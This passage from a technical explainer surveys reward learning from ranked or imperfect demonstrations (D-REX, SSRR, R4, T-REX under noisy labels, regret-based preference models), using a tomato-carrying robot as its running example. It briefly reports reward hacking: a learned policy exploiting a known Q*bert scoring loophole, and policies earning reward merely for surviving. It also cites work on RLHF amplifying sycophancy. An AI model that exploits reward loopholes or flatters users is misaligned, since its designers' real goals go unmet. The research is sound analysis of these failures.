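Over a run of 1,000 steps, the 60% clone makes about 400 wrong moves without noise and 750 with full noise. Chance matters little over so many steps, but D-REX trains on snippets. In 50 steps, noise levels of 0 and 0.05 differ by less than one wrong move on average, while chance typically shifts each count by three or four. Levels 0.3 apart differ by about five. This probably explains why, for the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs of noisy runs less than 0.3 apart and found that training became more stable. (Those robots have continuous actions, so the counts are only a rough guide.)

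The model assumes that β is the same in every state and that the states are independent. Neither assumption would hold for the tomato robot. Its clone might carry the plate well but always jerk it at lift-off, so β would be high in some states and near zero in others. A single early jerk would also set the tomatoes rolling and make every later state harder. The model also counts wrong actions rather than lost reward, so a harmless twitch of the gripper counts as much as tipping the plate over.

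To account for mistakes that lead to further mistakes, the paper adapts an earlier result on behavioural cloning to give an upper limit on the clone's losses. This limit grows with the noise level and with the square of the run's length. A rising upper limit allows for greater losses as noise increases but doesn't guarantee them. Pan and colleagues doubt that performance always falls steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks.

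### Degradation in practice

Measurements by Brown and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They cloned partly trained PPO agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, using one 1,000-step demonstration for each robot and ten demonstrations for each game. The clones' average true return fell almost steadily as noise increased, from roughly the demonstrator's average to the level of random play at ε = 1.

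Each point on these curves averages 5 runs for the robots or 20 for the games. D-REX's labels apply to single runs, which vary more than averages, so the curves make the ranking look somewhat more reliable than it is.

### Scores

The researchers next trained policies on the learned rewards. The last column below shows results for the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a much simpler reward of one point for every step the player stays alive. They tested this simpler reward only on the Atari games.

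| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
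| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. Its most convincing result was on HalfCheetah, where it scored 418% more than the demonstration, with little variation between runs. The clone scored −116 on this task, so a clone can be much worse than its demonstrator and still produce a useful ranking.

The 77% gain on Hopper is much less certain. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,574 and an average of 2,072, and GAIL's average was higher. In Q\*bert, D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so its huge score is weak evidence of skilled play. As with T-REX, the figures come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score.

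D-REX failed only in Pong, where its policy lost by 9.5 points on average and by 21 at worst, whereas the average demonstration won by 3.7. In the other six games, D-REX's worst result was better than the demonstrator's worst. In Breakout, for example, it never scored below 62, while the demonstrator's lowest score was 17.

These scores don't show whether noise gives a better or worse ranking than true returns, because D-REX started from better demonstrations than T-REX in most of the games the two studies share. In Breakout, for instance, D-REX's best demonstration scored 59 and T-REX's scored 32.

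D-REX passes its Atari rewards through the same sigmoid as T-REX, so its policies also earn reward just for staying alive. A comparison with policies trained on a reward of one point per step tests how much of the improvement comes from survival alone. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, this survival reward was enough to beat the best demonstration, so much of D-REX's improvement in those games may come from rewarding survival.

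In Enduro and Seaquest, a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing. The survival reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while D-REX scored 248 and 801. D-REX had clearly learned to do more than stay alive, but not necessarily from the noise ranking, because it was also given recordings of idle players, ranked as worst. Space Invaders may be a fairer test, since idling doesn't keep the player alive for long, and D-REX scored nearly twice as much as the survival reward in that game.

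To see what the rewards depended on, the researchers masked small patches of the screen and measured how the predicted reward changed. In Seaquest, the nearby enemies and the player's submarine had the most influence, and the frame just before a shark hit the submarine had the lowest predicted reward. In Pong, the reward depended on the ball and paddles but also on stray marks outside the playing field.

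### Learning from a learner's changes

Recordings of someone practising already include worse attempts, so there is no need to generate them with a noisy clone. The recordings also contain more information than a ranking, which shows only which attempts were worse overall. For example, if the operator stops jerking the plate at lift-off between attempts 3 and 7, that change suggests which part of attempt 3 was bad.

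Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer rewards from such changes. They compare the problem to watching a friend learn an unfamiliar board game and working out its aim from how the friend's play improves. Their method assumes that the learner updates its policy by a particular rule:

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Here π₂ is the policy after the update, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, including a bonus for varied behaviour, from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy. The number α controls how random the learner remains. If α is 1 and the updated learner chooses a gentle lift 73% of the time and a jerky one 27% of the time, Q must be about 1 higher for the gentle lift. An observer who knows both policies, α, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions can then recover a reward with the same best policy as the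 true one.

In a small grid world, one update raised the learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. A policy trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible.

Jacq and colleagues then used only recorded states and actions from PPO agents learning to control four simulated robots. They set the learner's score at the start of the observed period to 0 and its score at the end to 1. On this scale, policies trained on the recovered rewards scored 1.54 on Reacher (a robot arm), 1.53 on Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah, but −0.99 on Hopper. Hopper often falls over early in training, and the researchers suggest that the method may have wrongly assigned reward to lying on the ground.

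LOGEL, the method of Ramponi and colleagues, doesn't require every update to improve the policy. It assumes that the learner updates its policy in the direction that increases expected return fastest, although too large an update can still make the policy worse. LOGEL looks for a reward that would have produced the updates it observes. It found useful rewards for both Hopper and Reacher, but with considerable help. For Hopper, the reward could combine only two hand-picked quantities, distance moved and action size, which are close to what the task really rewards and penalises.

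*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network instead of hand-picked quantities. The method clones the learner's policy at successive stages, pooling consecutive recordings to get enough data for each clone. Larger pools supply more data but mix policies that differ more. The method also requires the learner's learning rate, which can be known for a program but is hard to imagine knowing for a human operator.

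*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what any observer can infer about a learner's reward. It first considers a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero over time. Such a learner might choose the best action from the start and never try another. Its behaviour would then fit both a reward that makes every other action worthless and one that makes all actions equally good. In general, an observer can identify only this kind of learner's preferred action in each state.

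An observer can learn more if the learner keeps making mistakes and makes serious ones less often than minor ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate how good each action is, with an average error that shrinks over time, if it knows how strongly the seriousness of a mistake affects the learner's choices. If the tomato operator often spills one tomato and rarely tips the whole plate, the observer can use those frequencies to estimate how much worse it is to tip the plate.

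## Is the order enough, or do the gaps between ranks matter?

In D-REX's training labels, a run with 1% noise and a run with 50% noise both count only as worse than a run with none. Leaving out the size of the difference can matter when results depend on chance. Suppose the tomato robot can carry the plate slowly and always deliver five tomatoes, or carry it fast and deliver all eight half the time and none otherwise. The slow carry is better, with an average of five tomatoes against four. Now suppose a learned reward function scores zero, five and eight tomatoes as 0, 5 and 12. The order is right, but the fast carry has an average reward of 6, against 5 for the slow carry, so a policy trained on this reward will choose the fast carry.

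Multiplying all the scores by ten would have done no harm. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains reward models on images, uses a pairwise loss because the absolute scale of a reward usually means little and the order matters more. But rescaling stretches every gap by the same factor. The fast carry wins in the example because one gap grew relative to the other, which a ranking allows.

### The midpoint result

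Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja and Matthew Gombolay raised this objection to D-REX in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. Their argument uses three runs with low, medium and high noise, whose predicted returns are r₁, r₂ and r₃. The pairwise loss, added up over the three pairs, is

L = log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₁))

Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and look for the best r₂. The last term doesn't contain r₂, so it plays no part. Raising r₂ increases the first term, because the medium run gets closer to the best one, and decreases the second, because it moves away from the worst one. The slope of each term is 1 − P for its pair. At the minimum the two slopes cancel, so both pairs must have the same P and therefore the same gap:

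r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃, which gives r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

This calculation doesn't use the noise levels. Say the clone delivers five tomatoes without noise, none with full noise, and 4.98 on average with 1% noise. With the outer returns fixed at 5 and 0, the first two terms total 0.69 if the middle run is given its accurate value of 4.98, and 0.16 if it is given the midpoint, 2.5. The loss is therefore lower at 2.5, and it would be lower by the same amount if the middle run had 50% noise.

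This result assumes training can set r₂ freely, but a reward network has to compute r₂ from the states in the run. A run with 1% noise passes through almost the same states as a run with none, so the network will give the two almost the same total reward.

Training on many snippets has a similar effect. When two noise levels are close, similar-looking snippets appear on both sides of the comparison, so the network does best by keeping P near 0.5, which means a small gap. Snippets from distant levels are easier to tell apart, so the gap can grow. The learned gaps therefore contain some information about distance, but they reflect how easily the network can tell two noise levels apart, which isn't the same as how much the noise reduces the reward. If noise makes the gripper twitch harmlessly, the twitching could widen the gap as much as spilled tomatoes do.

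Brown and colleagues spaced their noise levels almost evenly, so the 1% example also never arises in their experiments. With this spacing, the midpoint result implies that predicted returns will tend to fall in roughly equal steps as noise increases. With four or more runs, the best steps aren't exactly equal, but they still depend only on the order. The practical question is whether real performance also falls in equal steps.

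### Fitting a curve instead

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay's alternative, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates how performance falls as noise increases and trains the reward function to match that estimate. It has three phases.

The first phase uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which is related to GAIL. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations while training a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The second network contains a reward function, so AIRL produces an initial policy and an initial reward. SSRR then adds random actions to the policy at many noise levels, as D-REX does with its cloned policy, and uses the initial reward to estimate the return of each noisy run.

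These estimates are rough, so the second phase fits a smooth S-shaped curve through them:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level (written ε for D-REX), c sets the height of the drop, x₀ its position, k its steepness and direction, and y₀ the level at one end. For the tomato robot, the fit might give c = 5, x₀ = 0.3, k = −20 and y₀ = 0:

| Noise η | Return on the curve |
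|---|---|
| 0 | 4.99 |
| 0.01 | 4.98 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.00 |

The runs with 1% and 50% noise now have very different targets. In the third phase, SSRR discards the initial reward and trains a new reward network by ordinary regression. The loss is the squared difference between a run's predicted return and the value of the curve at its noise level:

L = average of (Σ r̂(s, a) − σ(η))²

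SSRR also trains on snippets, and sets each snippet's target in proportion to its length. A 50-step snippet from a 1,000-step run gets 5% of the run's target. This spreads the return evenly over the run, so a snippet in which the tomatoes fall gets the same target as an equally long snippet in which nothing happens. Training has to average out such errors, much as T-REX has to average out wrong snippet labels.

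SSRR needs no human labels, but it relies on the initial reward instead of D-REX's assumption about order. If AIRL has learned to reward hovering at the edge of the table, the curve will measure how quickly noise disrupts the hovering.

The initial reward may also be unreliable for much noisier runs, because AIRL's second network is trained only on the demonstrations and the current policy's behaviour. Noisy-AIRL, a modified version, exposes the network to a wider range of states by adding noise, up to a level of 0.25, to some of the policy's runs during training. It then weights each action by its probability under the noise-free policy divided by its probability under the noisy one. If the noisy policy jerks the plate 10% of the time and the noise-free policy would do so 1% of the time, each jerk gets a weight of one tenth.

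### How well the curve and the rewards fit

To test whether performance follows an S-shaped curve, the researchers trained agents to convergence on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, added noise and recorded the true returns. The curve fitted with an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The relationship they attribute to D-REX, presumably a straight line, averaged 0.812.

The Atari half of this evidence is weak because it used only five noise levels, and a curve with four parameters will pass close to almost any five steadily falling points. The robot tasks are more convincing because they used 20 levels. But all of these agents were fully trained, whereas SSRR has to work with estimated returns and with policies that imitate poor demonstrators.

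A more direct test compared the two losses on the same sets of noisy runs from three simulated robots. The researchers generated the runs with D-REX's cloning, AIRL and Noisy-AIRL, and produced five datasets for each. The table shows the average correlation between the learned reward's returns and the true returns.

| Robot | Source of noisy runs | SSRR loss | D-REX loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloning | 0.883 | 0.845 |
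| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | Cloning | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Ant | Cloning | 0.649 | 0.621 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 | 0.335 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 | 0.199 |

SSRR's loss did better in eight of the nine rows, and both losses failed in the ninth. But its lead was less than 0.1 in six of the eight. The choice of loss made a large difference only on Ant, with runs from AIRL or Noisy-AIRL. The source of the runs often mattered more. On Hopper, SSRR's correlation was about zero with cloned runs and 0.94 with runs from Noisy-AIRL.

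The average correlation for D-REX in the paper's abstract is about 0.75, but its Hopper figure comes from AIRL runs. With the cloned runs that D-REX uses, the average over the three robots is 0.48.

SSRR's rewards also ordered runs more accurately than D-REX's. On Ant, SSRR put 88% in the right order, compared with 68% for D-REX, and on the other two robots its accuracy was five to eight percentage points higher. Better-spaced returns therefore explain only part of the improvement.

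The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards:

| Robot | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

SSRR's policies scored 2.6 to 3.3 times as much as the best demonstration and, on average, 87.5% more than D-REX's policies. But for each method, the researchers trained five reward functions and used the one that correlated best with the ground-truth reward, which a real user wouldn't know.

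Choosing the best of SSRR's five correlations on each robot probably didn't create its lead, because the five were close together (with standard deviations of 0.025 or less). A bigger problem is that SSRR's policies also benefited from Noisy-AIRL, so the returns don't show how much of the lead comes from using the size of the noise and how much from having better runs to learn from.

### Other ways to make a policy worse

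SSRR's curve needs a series of progressively worse policies, but noise isn't the only way to produce them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, tried three alternatives under the name S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression). Each trains a separate AIRL policy for every level of quality:

- **Fewer demonstrations:** the policies learn from ten, six, three or one.
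- **Smaller networks:** the networks have between five layers and one.
- **Sparser weights:** a penalty of increasing strength pushes more and more of the policy network's weights towards zero.

The rest of the method is the same as in SSRR.

| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |
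| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

On HalfCheetah, sparser weights led to a policy that scored more than six times as high as the best demonstration and 2.8 times as high as SSRR. The comparison with SSRR is rough, because SSRR's returns are identical to those in the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations. The researchers again chose the rewards by their correlation with the true reward.

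On Ant, all three alternatives scored below the demonstrations' average of 1,298, and their returns were similar. The simulator's standard reward gives Ant about 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps, so these policies may have learned to do little more than stand still.

One likely cause is that the "worse" policies weren't always worse. Chen and colleagues found that a penalty strength of 10 produced a policy that acted randomly, while strengths of 1 and 100 both produced good ones. S3RR also uses assumed distances between its levels. It spaces the numbers of demonstrations evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, which places six demonstrations at 0.44, but performance may not change in proportion.

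### Do other methods gain from using distances?

Later work has tried to use distances while keeping the pairwise loss. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) adds a second loss that makes the network's internal representation reflect how far apart two noisy policies are. The method outperformed SSRR and D-REX on simulated robots when results were averaged over three training runs.

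A simpler change is to require a minimum gap in reward. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) trains the reward so that the better behaviour in each pair scores at least k more than the worse one. This sets the scale of the reward, but if k is the same for every pair, it gives no information about how much better one behaviour is than the other.

*ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models to learn how strong each preference is. With error-free preferences, policies trained on its rewards scored 5,624 on HalfCheetah and 3,742 on a simulated walking robot, compared with 5,307 and 2,961 for a plain Bradley–Terry reward. With slightly noisy preferences, the advantage on HalfCheetah disappeared (5,204 compared with 5,228). Returns also varied a lot between runs, so these results suggest a benefit but don't establish its size.

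Exact scores record the gaps between ranks, which pairwise comparisons leave out, but training on scores does not always work better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical study of this choice, describes the evidence as inconsistent. Pairwise training has improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning and in judging speech quality, even where numerical scores were available. On Atari games, neither approach consistently led to better play. An inaccurate score may be worse than a correct comparison, and this could also be a problem for SSRR's estimated returns.

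### Ratings as a middle way

A person who watches the ten tomato attempts could also rate each one as bad, fair or good. These ratings require less precision than numerical scores and, unlike comparisons, can show that two attempts are both terrible. But they require human labelling, which D-REX and SSRR avoid.

An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), divides the range of possible returns into one band per rating and trains the network to put each run in the right band. Its loss pulls all the "fair" runs towards the middle of the "fair" band, even if some are much better than others. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that this kind of loss ignores the order of the ratings by treating them as unrelated categories, so it also tries regression.

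Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use the order without setting any bands. Their method, R4, works in four steps:

1. Pick one run from each rating class, such as a bad, a fair and a good attempt, with ratings 0, 1 and 2.
2. Predict the return of each run.
3. Rank the runs by predicted return.
4. Take the average squared difference between ranks and ratings as the loss.

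If the network ranks the fair attempt above the good one, the ranks are 0, 2 and 1, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks, like a count of wrongly ordered pairs, provide no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses "soft" ranks that change gradually.

The researchers prove that the rewards that minimise this loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated run a higher return than every lower-rated one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes and that the network can represent the true reward. Under these assumptions, R4 never excludes the true reward, whereas RbRL can. But R4 doesn't recover the gaps between returns, because the loss uses only the order of the ratings. Average returns of 1, 2 and 3 for bad, fair and good runs fit the ratings no better than returns of 1, 2 and 100.

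A further analysis shows that noisy ratings still produce the right order as long as better runs get higher ratings on average, because each run's rank moves towards its average rating.

In tests with simulated ratings from a fixed dataset, R4 led to higher average returns than RbRL on all three tasks, although on each task the difference was statistically significant on only one of two measures (final return or overall performance during training). When feedback was given during training, R4 achieved significantly higher final returns than RbRL and three preference-based methods on four of six tasks.

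The order of runs didn't fully explain these results. On a simulated running task, the reward from PEBBLE, a preference-based method, agreed much better with the true ranking of runs than R4's did (0.88 against 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet R4's policy scored higher, at 748 against PEBBLE's 464. The two agreement figures are hard to compare, though, because each was measured on runs from that method's own training.

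Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate short clips of two simulated robots, and trained rewards on 100 ratings from each person for each robot. R4 averaged 1,410 on Hopper, compared with 724 for RbRL, and also did significantly better on a robot arm. Participants could choose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. A 3 from one person could therefore mean something different from a 3 from another, which is a good reason not to treat the distances between human ratings as measurements.

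## How accurate must the ranking be?

Both people and automatic procedures make mistakes when ranking demonstrations. T-REX needs most pairs of demonstrations to be in the right order, and it assumes that snippets cut from two demonstrations usually have the same order as the full demonstrations. D-REX needs noisier runs to be worse. The Bradley–Terry loss assumes that each comparison judges total reward and that mistakes are more likely when the totals are close. All of these assumptions fail at times. The harm depends partly on the number of mistakes and partly on whether they are all biased in the same direction.

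### Wrong pairs in T-REX

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested how errors in the ranking affect T-REX. They sorted the nine worst Hopper demonstrations by true return, then repeatedly swapped random neighbours in the list. The error rate was the share of the 36 pairs of demonstrations in the wrong order. Averaged over nine runs at each error rate, performance declined gradually, and T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs, or roughly five of the 36.

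Swapping neighbours is a mild error, because neighbours in a sorted list tend to be close in quality. A rater who put the best attempt last would create eight wrong pairs (22%), including the pair with the largest difference. The 15% figure may therefore be optimistic for other kinds of mistakes.

The researchers also collected human rankings for the Atari games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, watched two of a game's 12 demonstrations side by side and chose the better one or answered "not sure". Each pair received six labels. The researchers used the majority label and discarded pairs that ended in a tie or in "not sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

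The last column below repeats the scores from the D-REX study for rewarding survival alone.

| Game | Pairs in the right order | Best demonstration | T-REX, crowd labels | T-REX, true order | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 | 69 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 | 624 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 | 1 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 | −5 |
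| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 | – |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0 | 587 | 0 |

With crowd labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The paper's main text reports label accuracy of 63% to 88%, but that range excludes Enduro, where the labels were only slightly better than guessing.

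T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider with more than a third of its pairs wrong, but the ranking may have contributed little there or in Q\*bert. T-REX's sigmoid also rewards staying alive, and in both games survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration comfortably. T-REX scored far above the survival reward in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, which had the three most accurate sets of labels. In Enduro, where survival earns nothing, its score fell from 587 with the true order to about zero with the crowd's. The crowd study therefore fits a tolerance of perhaps 10% to 20% wrong pairs, close to the Hopper result, better than a tolerance of 37%. Eight games are too few to settle the matter, and T-REX failed in Hero even with the true order.

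Six labels per pair should have removed most careless mistakes. If each worker is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in about 75% of untied pairs. If each is right 75% of the time, that rises to 96%. So in Beam Rider and Enduro, either the workers were close to guessing or many of them made the same mistakes. Brown and colleagues regard the labels as a worst case, since the workers hadn't given the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random.

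### Why random errors partly average out

Even a perfect ranking produces some wrong snippet labels. In the earlier example with two 50-step attempts, the plate was level for 40 steps of attempt 7 and 15 steps of attempt 3. Suppose T-REX draws one step from each. The step from attempt 7 is level and the other tilted 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). The reverse happens 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), and otherwise the two steps look the same. So even though attempt 7 is much better, about one in ten of the pairs that differ has the wrong label. If the attempts had 30 and 25 level steps instead, four in ten of those pairs would be labeled wrong.

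Wrong labels of this kind weaken the learned reward without reversing it. In this example, the loss is lowest when the score for "level" exceeds the score for "tilted" by the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong labels, ln(0.56 / 0.06) = 2.23. The next table shows what happens if a careless rater also flips some labels at random.

| Labels flipped at random | Right labels, among pairs that differ | Learned gap between "level" and "tilted" |
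|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.23 |
| 15% | 78% | 1.28 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 |

The gap stays positive until half the labels are flipped, and any positive gap favours a level plate. But with few labels, chance can easily reverse a small gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of them mislabelled by simulated Bradley–Terry noise. The results still followed the scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

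T-REX has far fewer judgements to average over, only 66. An error in one affects the labels of every snippet pair cut from the two demonstrations it compares, so drawing 6,000 snippet pairs doesn't average out the error as 6,000 independent judgements would.

### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose the raters all favour faster runs without realising it. They value saving ten seconds as much as delivering one more tomato, but the real task rewards only deliveries.

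| Attempt | Tomatoes delivered | Seconds taken | Raters' score (tomatoes − seconds / 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 25 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 0.0 |
| D | 1 | 25 | −1.5 |
| E | 0 | 30 | −3.0 |

The raters wrongly put B above A and get the other nine pairs right. This 10% error rate is within the range that T-REX tolerated on Hopper. But if the reward function learns the raters' rule, a careful carry that delivers all eight tomatoes in 40 seconds scores 4.0 and a five-second dash that delivers five scores 4.5, so the robot will learn to dash.

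These five attempts don't force the reward function to learn that exact rule, but more comparisons from the same raters would bring the function closer to it. Extra data therefore makes the problem worse here. Majority voting doesn't help either, because the raters all agree that B is better.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates biased raters in the same way, by adding a fixed bias to the true reward and varying its strength. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias that may affect language models, in which raters prefer answers that agree with the user's stated view. A reward model can learn to reward this agreement. Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias, because raters favour agreement on either side.

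### When more noise is not worse

D-REX's automatic rankings can contain both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues point out that noise has little effect while a robot is idle and much more while it is manoeuvring. If only the 20 steps of lift-off matter for the tomato robot, and a single random command during those steps spills everything, then a run with 5% noise gets through lift-off without a spill 36% of the time, and a run with 10% noise 12% of the time. When D-REX compares one run of each, the noisier run is worse in 31% of cases, better in 8% and equally good or bad in 61%. Most of these labels are uninformative and some are wrong, but the errors are random, so more runs will help.

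More runs don't help if the clone is worse than random behaviour, because D-REX then ranks the noise levels in reverse. Chen and colleagues give the example of a simulated cheetah that should run forwards. A policy that runs backwards would score lower than random movements, which would leave the cheetah roughly where it started. Even with a clone that runs forwards, the noisy runs would include few examples of running backwards, so the reward function would be trained on little evidence that running backwards is worse than standing still.

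The assumption can also fail in tasks where doing little is safe. Suppose the tomato robot's clone drops three of its eight tomatoes with no noise, all eight at 25% noise, and none at 100% noise, because its twitching arms never lift the plate. If the true reward counts deliveries, the returns are 5, 0 and 0, which roughly fits D-REX's ranking. If the true reward instead only subtracts a point for each dropped tomato, the returns are −3, −8 and 0, so the noisiest runs are the best. D-REX can't check which case applies because the true reward is hidden.

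Ranking idle play last, as D-REX does in the Atari games, carries the same risk. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that in extremely risky settings, doing nothing may always be the best action, and leave such tasks to future work. A person could often catch a reversed ranking by watching a few runs from each noise level, but this would bring back a small amount of human labelling.

### Do people compare total rewards?

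The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of a general rule in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this rule can go wrong when some options are similar. Participants chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group also saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there and just as short. The general rule treats these as separate options and predicts that only 23% will go left, but 41% did. The paper's model, LESS, makes similar paths share their weight. It predicted 47.5%, which wasn't significantly different from the observed 41%, although the second group had only 37 people.

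*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* cites this work as an objection to D-REX's loss. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a comparison between two runs has no third option to draw choices away from either, and because D-REX's labels come from noise levels rather than human choices. Similarity may matter more when people compare the pairs, since they may be more likely to make mistakes when two runs look alike, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not account for this.

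A more serious criticism is that people may not judge short clips by total reward. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads towards a wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts close to a crash but avoids it with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

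Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest return still achievable from a state. Suppose a crash costs 50 points and a scrape costs 1. The first car starts with V = 0 and ends with an unavoidable crash ahead, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second car can't avoid the scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

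To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them, including some answers of "same". Regret predicted the answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability given to a person's actual answer was therefore 57% for regret, 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing, so neither model came close to predicting individual answers.

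The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the total-reward model when training sets were small. Both always did when the sets were large, so enough data made up for the total-reward model's lower accuracy. However, Knox and colleagues had chosen a second batch of clips specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without them. The regret model has a practical drawback, because it needs the best achievable return under a reward function that is still being learned. Knox and colleagues had to approximate that return.

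The choice of model matters less when people rank whole attempts. If two attempts start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, ranking them by regret gives the same order as ranking them by total reward. Someone ranking the ten tomato recordings for T-REX is roughly in this situation. The two rankings are more likely to differ for the short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people.

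Another option is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to compare clips by either total reward or regret, and their answers then closely matched the rule they had learned. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the rules, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question was simpler but had significant effects only in some cases.

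### Newer methods for unreliable labels

Research on wrong labels has mostly flipped them uniformly at random. RIME, a 2024 method, trusts a label if it roughly agrees with the reward model's current prediction, and flips labels that seem wrong. It performed well with up to 30% random errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on errors that depend on what is being compared. A program labelled pairs of runs by their true returns, and the researchers then flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. These are RIME's average returns on HalfCheetah over five runs:

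| Labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly for runs with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| For runs with similar predicted returns | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| For runs similar in both ways | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

RIME did worst when the errors fell on pairs that its reward model could barely separate, because a wrong label there doesn't contradict a confident prediction. Across three simulated robots and eight patterns of error, returns were lower with 10% patterned errors than with 10% random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons. Many of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and on a simulated walker several patterns did less harm than random errors.

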